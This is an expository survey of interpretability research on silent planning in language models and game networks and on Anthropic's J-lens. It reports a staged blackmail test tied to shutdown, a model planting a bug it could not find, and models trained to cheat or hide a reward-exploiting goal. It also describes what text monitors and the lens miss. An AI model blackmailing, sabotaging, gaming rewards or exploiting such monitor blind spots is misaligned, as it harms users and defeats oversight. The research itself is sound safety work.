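A model can also compute something early that is useful later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is useless for predicting the next token but will help at later positions. With breadcrumbs, the computation that helps most with the next token also happens to help at later positions.

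Ordinary training encourages pre-caching because it adjusts the computation at each position to improve predictions at that position and all later ones. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which each position learned only to predict its own next token. If pre-caching matters, myopic models should do worse than ordinary ones.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which the answer often depended on the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten inputs. The ordinary model computed each sine as its input arrived and added the sines up later. In one version of the task, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

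With real text, the difference was much smaller. A model with GPT-2's architecture had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context without learning to prepare anything for later positions. In experiments with the Pythia models, pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested (2.8 billion parameters).

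Even pre-caching is not planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. The sines in the artificial task are used to compute a later answer, but they don't change any of the steps before that answer.

### A rhyme planned at the line break

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2025 a group at Anthropic asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The group's attribution graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model started the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated these word features.

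When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, with no comparison using "like". In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for making comparisons, which explains why the comparison disappeared. The representation therefore meets both conditions for planning.

The group also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, usually after writing a line that suited that word. In the carrot couplet, this steering worked only at the line-break token.

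Suppressing the model's own "rabbit" features is a stronger test than inserting a feature, because insertion shows only that the model can follow a plan placed there. The group found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined. The dictionary may have missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. Because the graphs held attention patterns fixed, they don't show why attention heads moved information about the rhyme to the line break or later retrieved the plan from it.

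### The same rhyme in other models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same mechanism in 14 open models from three families. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the residual stream at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes worked much better than probes at the first word of the second line. The rhyming word was eight tokens away on average, and in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

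However, the line break may hold a record of how the first line ended even if the model never uses it. To test whether it does, Ma and Rui patched in activations from a first line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the new ending when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the line break |
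|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information the probe found at the line break. The other models relied on the first line's rhyme word while writing the second line. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the rhyme word stopped having an effect at around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to have one.

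Ma and Rui traced this handover to attention. Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, so a search that tested heads one at a time would have found nothing. They then ranked the heads by attention from the line break to the rhyme word, and patched several of the top heads together. Patching three had almost no effect, but patching five gave the new rhyme 46% of the time. Isolating the route from the rhyme word through these heads gave it 57% of the time, which is 90% of the best result from replacing the whole residual stream at one layer. Patching MLP layers at the line break had no effect. The result is clear, but these patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts.

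In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme by adding the average difference between activations on lines with the new ending and lines with the old one. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

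A change at the last word doesn't by itself show a plan, because it alters the model's record of the first line, and a model that improvised its rhymes would also respond to that. Maar and colleagues therefore checked whether the rest of the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word, leaving text such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and let the model finish it. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance.

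This shows that the rhyme influenced the words before it, but perhaps only the last few. A model that selected "in the night" only three words before the end would pass the test. The subject of the first line may also explain part of the effect, since a line ending in "pain" might lead to a gloomy second line that naturally ends in "rain".

### How planning changes with size

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. They studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using features from transcoders. When they steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line toward a new rhyme, the larger models ended the second line with that rhyme about 40% of the time. They then kept the steering on and had the model supply only the last word of the second line. The new rhyme was as likely after the original wording as after the wording written under steering, so the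 steered wording did not lead up to the new rhyme any better.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even a 14-billion-parameter model seldom plans far ahead. Their different tests explain some of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues count any above-chance influence on the words before the rhyme as planning. Hanna and Ameisen's test may miss a weak influence, because steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme after either line. Their automatic search also missed many of the rhyme features.

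Planning one word ahead appears more reliably. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model needs to output "an" if it is going to output "accountant". Qwen3 14B used "an" for more than 80% of the words that need it, while the two smallest models always used "a". Features for the planned word were active at "is", and removing them made "an" less likely. When mid-sized models got the article wrong, making these features five times as strong helped greatly. The features worked partly through others that promote "a" or "an", so the result isn't just a direct link between "accountant" and "an". But these interventions barely affected words that take "a", the article the models already favoured.

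A model can also plan on some tasks and not on others. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the line about the carrot, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of the features they examined passed their test for planning, so the model seems to have chosen its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. On some programming problems, however, it did plan. Asked to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, it began its program with the list's name because it was going to sort the list. When the researchers suppressed a "sort" feature at the position just before the name, the model started a different program, never sorted the list, and failed the tests.

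*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that how far ahead a model prepares depends on its task. Information about future tokens faded quickly when models generated strings from a formal grammar but persisted when they had to find a path. One couplet is therefore weak evidence of how much a model plans in general.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In some chess puzzles, the right move depends on what happens afterwards. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. The paper uses only the network, which processes a position once and chooses a move, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it.

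The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent something about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

They patched one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's square and the altered square, patching the most important other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

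The network then has to bring this information back to the first move. A head in layer 12, L12H12, often attends from the square of the first move to the square of the third. Setting that one attention weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and did much more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention patterns follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They took the heads that match the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles used for this test. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

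A probe also predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights. These results fit the definition of planning well because the network represents a future move and uses that representation to choose an earlier one.

The role of L12H12 may be specific to certain puzzles. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that Leela looks as far ahead as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. But L12H12 mattered most in one group of puzzles, and two other groups did not respond strongly to patching any single head. Look-ahead in those two groups may be spread over several heads.

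Even when researchers find a plan inside a network, the network may not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that patterns Leela learned in training can override its look-ahead.

### Routes planned square by square

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

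The network has three layers, each with an 8 × 8 grid of cells that matches the board. Each cell holds 32 numbers, which the network updates three times before each move. The researchers trained a probe to predict, from a square's cell, which way the next box to leave that square would go, or that no box would leave it again. They trained another to predict the direction from which the player would next arrive. These probes were far better than probes given only the board. Adding the neighbouring cells to their input barely helped, so each cell seems to hold the plan for its own square.

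Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first attempt was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate over the 15 extra updates this allowed.

To test whether the network used these plans, they built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the cells along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one:

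$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the content of the cell for square $(x, y)$, and $w_k$ is the probe's vector for direction $k$ or for "never". Depending on the layer, the player took the longer path in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the longer way in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar size produced the longer route in about 30% of attempts for the player and 4% to 32% for the box. The effect on the player is therefore convincing in every layer, and the effect on boxes is clearest in the last layer.

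### One position or several?

These plans differ in where researchers found them and in how they affect the next step.

| Network and task | Where the plan is | How it affects earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, "a" or "an" | The position where the model chooses the article | Through features at the same position |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplet | The line break | Through attention that the graphs left unexplained |
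| Gemma 2 9B, couplet | The last word of line one and the line break | Two heads carry it to later words, and MLP layers turn it into a choice of word |
| Leela, chess | The square where a future move lands | Heads such as L12H12 carry it to the square of the first move |
| Sokoban network | Cells all over the board, in every layer | Through repeated updates that combine neighbouring cells |

A method that reads the residual stream at one position could find the first two plans. It would also have found a rhyme at the line break in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, but neither model used it there. The convenient site is often the right place to look for planning, but researchers need to intervene to know whether they have found a plan or information the model does not use.

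Except in the "a" or "an" task, the transformers needed attention to move information between positions. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues steered the rhyme at the line break, then tried to reproduce the effect by patching just two attention heads in later layers. In the four couplets they analysed, this recovered between 59% and 93% of the change in word choice. The two heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually influenced the output only towards the end of the second line, so their attention patterns alone would not have shown when the plan mattered.

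MLP layers had no measurable role in moving rhyme information to the line break in Gemma 3 27B, but in Gemma 2 9B, patching the later MLP layers recovered almost all of the steering effect. The stage a researcher tests can therefore affect whether planning appears to depend on heads or MLP layers.

### What game-playing networks can show

Leela and the Sokoban network show that training can produce look-ahead that nobody programmed. They are also good test cases. For example, a chess puzzle has a known best line, so researchers know which future move to look for and which squares of the board to examine.

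Language models offer neither advantage. In Leela, the square for a future move already has its own position, and every square can attend to every other. A language model has no position for a word it hasn't reached, so it has to keep any plan for that word at an earlier position. Ordinary text also has many acceptable continuations and no list of correct future words to compare with a probe's predictions.

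Leela may also make attention look more important than it usually is. Each of its MLP layers has only 1,024 neurons, a third as many as in GPT-2 small, although the two models' residual streams have the same width. Attention therefore accounts for about 60% of the main weights in each layer, compared with a third in GPT-2 small. Leela also learned from games in which an earlier version searched through future moves, so part of its training was to imitate the results of search.

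Jenner and colleagues present Leela as an existence proof and draw no immediate conclusions about language models. The Sokoban network differs even more from a language model, since it isn't a transformer and has no attention heads. Neither network shows where a language model would keep a plan to deceive someone over several conversations. The rhyme experiments don't show this either, because the plans they study extend over a single line.

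### Plans that a model writes down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might write that it will check the budget and then compare three suppliers. It might then use that text hundreds of tokens later. Maar and colleagues call such planning explicit because the plan is in the model's output rather than only in its activations.

No single component does the planning. The model runs all its layers again for every token it writes, and each run can use earlier tokens and the activations computed for them. If GPT-2 small wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, each of its 144 heads would run at 2,000 positions. That would give 288,000 head outputs to patch and about two million attention weights per head. A head that retrieves the first step of the plan at one token may do something unrelated at the next.

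Researchers can test a written plan without finding any of these sites. They can change a sentence, let the model continue, and see whether its later steps change. Merrill and Srivastava did something similar to find where a model committed to deception. This test locates a decision in the text, but it doesn't show which components produced it.

The model may also not follow the plan it writes. When the Anthropic group asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described carrying the one. Its features showed that it had instead combined an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

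Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. They see this as implicit planning, in which the model represents the answer internally while it writes the steps. This is plausible, but the model could also be using the hint again at every step, since it stays in the prompt, much as Qwen and Llama go back to the rhyme word. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the model's representation of the answer while leaving the hint unchanged.

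Tracing this kind of reasoning is harder than tracing a rhyme because there may be no single word to start from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or recommending a product, and working backwards to find what influenced it. They note that few researchers have tried this.

A monitor that reads a model's text would miss any planning the model doesn't write down, so how much a model can plan this way matters a lot for safety. In these experiments, language models silently planned a word, a short phrase or at most a line of verse. The largest open model tested had 70 billion parameters, and none of the models, open or closed, is among today's most capable. Hanna and Ameisen expect reinforcement learning to encourage planning more than ordinary text prediction does, because a model in reinforcement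 learning has to continue from its own earlier mistakes, while text prediction training supplies the correct earlier words even when the model would have chosen badly.

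## Can a model's silent reasoning be read from its middle layers?

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that some of the reasoning a model does without writing it down depends on a small set of directions in the middle layers of the residual stream. They also reported that a method that takes little compute can translate these directions into words. These findings are the strongest evidence so far that a part of a model researchers can easily read is also one the model relies on.

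### From an activation to a list of words

The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents concepts differently than it does in the last layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the layers that the logit lens skips. It estimates which words would become more likely, now or later in the text, if an activation changed slightly.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change $\delta$ there changes the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$ by approximately

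$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

The matrix in front of $\delta$ is called a Jacobian. It gives the rate at which each number in the later vector changes with each number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

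To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own final steps, normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The highest entries are the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. Suppose that strengthening a "spider" direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in most texts, and raises the score for "8" by 3 but only in the one text in a thousand that asks about legs. The average effects are 0.5 and 0.003, so the lens links the direction to "spider".

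The tuned lens, an older method, trains its correction for each layer to predict the model's final output, so it tends to skip the steps before the answer. On one prompt, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens already showed "red" at the first of those layers. Even with only ten texts in its average, the J-lens found unspoken intermediate steps better than either older lens.

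### The J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of these vectors one could build any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from only a few of them:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S| \le k,\; c_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

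Here $v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$, and $k$ is usually at most 25. An activation is the sum of its J-space component, which is the nearest point in this set, and a remainder.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the researchers used for most experiments, the lens gives meaningful words from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that its output is mostly noise, and afterwards it mainly shows the next token, as expected so close to the output. Because the researchers found this band using the lens, they also looked for a change at 38% without it. They replaced one country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed, but from about 38% onwards it jumped between them.

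Within the band, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once. Many of them stand for related words, so the number of separate ideas is smaller. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared at a time across the whole band.

The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, so a researcher who judged importance by size might ignore it.

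### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside an activation. They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, calculate how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(c_{\text{swapped}} - c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the two amounts even when the vectors overlap. The rest of the activation stays the same.

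Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. A swap could also change a planned rhyme and the word leading up to it.

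These swaps don't show that the J-space is special, because directions outside it might work equally well. The researchers therefore built concept vectors without the lens, split each one into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one experiment, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five answers. In the other, the model answered questions that required an intermediate step, and a swap succeeded if the new answer ranked first.

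| What they swapped | Naming an item | Question with a middle step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming experiment, the part inside the J-space made up only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance, and the researchers scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. The contrast between 59% and 5% is partly a result of the method. The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so we should expect those directions to control which word the model names.

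The questions with a middle step are better evidence because "spider" has to affect a later computation rather than appear in the answer. On these questions, the part outside the J-space worked 28% of the time. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers stopped that part from changing the J-space, so it seems to act mainly through the J-space.

One J-lens vector can also serve several computations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes swapping "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to fit China. If the model had stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit would have changed at most one answer. But swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials overall, including 42 of 48 with countries and none of 48 with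 small numbers.

### Computation that bypasses the J-space

Some behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space even when the relevant concept is represented in it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

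In other cases, the concept isn't in the J-space at all. To break lines at the right width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with regular line breaks, the lens showed no numbers, although the model broke its lines in about the right places. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. A monitor using the lens would have missed the count while the model was using it for ordinary writing.

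The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Removing them across the largest range of layers tested reduced accuracy on questions with an intermediate step to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely fell. On school maths problems, the removal did much less harm when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

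Even when a calculation uses the J-space, some of its steps happen outside it. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. Swapping 21 or 42 for another number changed the answer as expected, but swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect. The first sum therefore seems to happen outside the J-space, and only its result appears there. When the researchers built an attribution graph from J-lens vectors, most of the influence on the answer came through the remainder that those vectors did not account for.

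### Heads that relay its contents

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry J-space contents between token positions by giving the OV circuit of every head in the band two scores. The first measured how much more the head amplifies J-lens vectors than random directions. The second measured whether the head copies each word faithfully, so that what it writes for "spider" resembles the vector for "spider" more than the vectors for other words. They call the top 1% of heads on both scores broadcast heads.

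They then removed these heads and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the words in the lens's top 25 stayed there, compared with 86% after removing random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at just 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

Removing the broadcast heads had a much larger effect on one kind of report. The researchers told the model that they might have inserted a concept into its activations and asked what it detected. While it read the question, they added the J-lens vector for a word. The model named the word 54% of the time with all its heads and 9% of the time without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads did not reduce the rate.

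Ordinary text prediction is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter for silent reasoning, and a researcher who measured only the next token might dismiss the broadcast heads. The two scores identify heads by what they copy, so they don't explain why a head attends to one position rather than another. J-lens vectors also matched the query and key weights less strongly than the value and output weights. What determines where this information goes remains largely unexplained.

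MLP layers respond to the J-space too. In the middle of the band, they amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions.

### Audits for hidden strategy and test awareness

One experiment suggests that concealment may involve the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that hinted at a concept. For a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, they asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector early in the band barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Hiding something also requires avoiding certain answers, though this task is far simpler than deceiving someone.

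The most detailed audit used a staged blackmail scenario. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, words such as "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice.

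The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments related to tests and fiction. The share of replies in which the model described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 replies to 13, or 7%. With the vectors removed, the model still refused in most replies, usually on ethical grounds.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggests there a less interesting explanation for this result. Removing the vectors may stop the model from writing words such as "test", and a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may then behave differently. He still expects some real effect, because the roughly 52 unaltered replies that didn't mention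 a test contained no blackmail either. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce a 7% blackmail rate, we would expect about four attempts among them. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because there were only six prompts.

Other examples came from audits of newer models. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, the model ignored them without explanation. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda found this impressive because he would not have thought of that explanation himself. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written any word associated with deception.

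These cases show that the lens can suggest explanations, but they don't show how often it would raise false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues partly measured this for test awareness. They scored transcripts of Opus 4.6 by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. Of 16 sets of evaluation transcripts, 12 scored higher on average than real coding sessions and 10 scored higher than real conversations. The score therefore gives some evidence of whether a model is in a test, but it doesn't cleanly separate tests from real use. The model may also have processed some of the evaluations as real use.

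### Two models trained to have hidden flaws

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on two model organisms. The first was trained on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers compared it with a normal model on 40 ordinary coding requests, forcing each reply to begin with "I" and reading the lens at that word. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were prominent in the lens output for the model trained to cheat, even when there was no test to cheat on. These words were almost absent for the normal model.

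The words were already prominent after the model was trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. Reinforcement learning strengthened them, and later safety training weakened them. The lens may have detected an intention that the documents created, or it may have detected the documents' subject. Nanda notes that narrow training can leave a model constantly representing the training topic.

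The same doubt applies to the second model, which Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models and to keep this secret. At the start of its replies, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even for a question such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared there in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens did not show them in the model that had it.

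This would have been a useful clue for the teams that spent days looking for the objective. But the researchers already knew which words to look for, and most other words in the lists were ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat".

### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues say they "do not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. The line-break experiment illustrates one of their reasons. A misaligned behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might become automatic and no longer use the J-space. If so, the lens would be best at detecting plans that a model works out afresh and worst at detecting habits, even though a habit of deceiving could be just as harmful.

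Another reason is that the lens has vectors only for single tokens, and many concepts need several. Even "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". The researchers tried to fix this with a "template lens", which averages the activations just before a chosen word in many short passages. It decoded "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. However, someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

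It is also unclear what the first third of the model contains. These early layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form the lens can't read. The mixed-country experiment shows that something changes about 38% of the way through the model, but it doesn't rule out the second possibility.

A readable list doesn't show how its words fit together. If "fake", "user" and "report" appear together, the model may be flagging the user's report as possibly fake, or it may be about to write a fake report for the user. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they haven't identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

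### Checks outside Anthropic

Nanda and two colleagues built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 texts. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the detailed results were mixed.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Finding and changing a middle step in another language | Replicated |
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
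| Separate band of middle layers | Present, but less clean and with overlapping sub-bands |
| Changing the middle step of a factual question | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The swaps on factual questions are the main evidence that the model reasons with the J-space. But if the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, swapping "France" for another country might change the answer only because it also changes "Paris" a little. In the Claude models, swaps of the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation. Nanda couldn't rule it out in Qwen, and he suspects that his questions were too easy. He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model.

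*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a smaller check using Gemma 3 4B and a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports using the J-lens to read activations in a small model, but the article doesn't try a swap. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) already relies on the J-lens to describe directions in words, but doesn't test it.

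Nanda also suggests why the lens works. If many components produce a concept and many others use it, a shared direction is useful, much as a common file format is useful for separate programs. Some components may use the concept just to output the word for it, so the shared direction should partly align with that word's direction. This suggests the lens would miss concepts that only one circuit produces and only one other circuit reads, because those two circuits don't require a shared direction.

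The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to all its specialised processes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels between it and the J-space. Separately, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Eleos AI, point out that a language model may not divide into specialised processes like this. It would presumably have many circuits that the J-space doesn't directly affect. Those circuits matter more for a safety monitor than whether the comparison with the brain is right.

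### Descriptions in whole sentences

Other methods describe an activation in ordinary language instead of listing words. In a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, one model learns to write descriptions that a second model can use to rebuild the activation. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation.

The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 reads about 71% of the way through the model, well inside the band where the J-lens works.

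In audit transcripts of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the autoencoder to look for places where the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Gurnee and colleagues used their J-lens to score about 94,000 positions, each at the start of one of the model's turns. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of them (0.2%). A flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one 85% of the time. This agreement gives some support to both methods, although Nanda notes that both may depend on the same link between activations and the model's vocabulary.

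The researchers also compared the J-lens and the autoencoder as tools for an automated auditor, which had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented internally in six transcripts. On four transcripts, the auditor did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10 with the J-lens, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the autoencoder.

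The correct answers, however, came from the study that introduced the autoencoder, so the comparison favored that method. In one of the two transcripts, a user writes in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replies in Russian. According to the autoencoder's output, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed nothing Russian at those positions. The J-lens may have missed the representation, or the autoencoder's output may have described one that wasn't there.

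An autoencoder can invent content because its two models are trained together. Suppose the describing model starts to mention a lawyer whenever an activation comes from a tense conversation. The rebuilding model can learn that "lawyer" means tension and rebuild the activation accurately, so training would reward the false detail even though no lawyer was involved. Oracles can also produce fluent answers with no basis in the activation, and a leading question can add to this risk by suggesting the answer.

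Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with an "oracle lens" for Claude Haiku 4.5. It generates ten short phrases for each activation, and a separate model turns each phrase into a direction. The researchers train and freeze that second model beforehand, so it can't adapt to false details. In the blackmail scenario, the phrases included "personal leverage over him", which is much clearer than the fragment "black". But on average the phrases accounted for only 31% of the variation in the rescaled activations, far less than an autoencoder reproduces. The researchers suspect that the oracle lens produces fewer false details than the autoencoder, but they haven't measured the rate for either method.

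## How should effort be divided between easy and hard sites?

Even if most deception and planning happens at sites that are hard to study, researchers may be right to search the easy ones first. Search theory, which the US Navy used in 1968 to find a lost submarine, gives a rule for when to start with the easy sites and when to move on to the hard ones.

### Where to look next

Suppose an object lies in one of several boxes. For box $j$, let $p_j$ be the chance that the object is there, $q_j$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there, and $t_j$ the time a search takes. To find the object as quickly as possible on average, always search the box with the highest value of

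$$\frac{p_j\,q_j}{t_j}$$

Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits this rule to Blackwell and Black, who derived it independently. After a failed search of box $j$, Bayes' theorem lowers the chance that the object is in that box and raises the chance for every other box $i$:

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j(1-q_j)}{1-p_j q_j}, \qquad p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1-p_j q_j}$$

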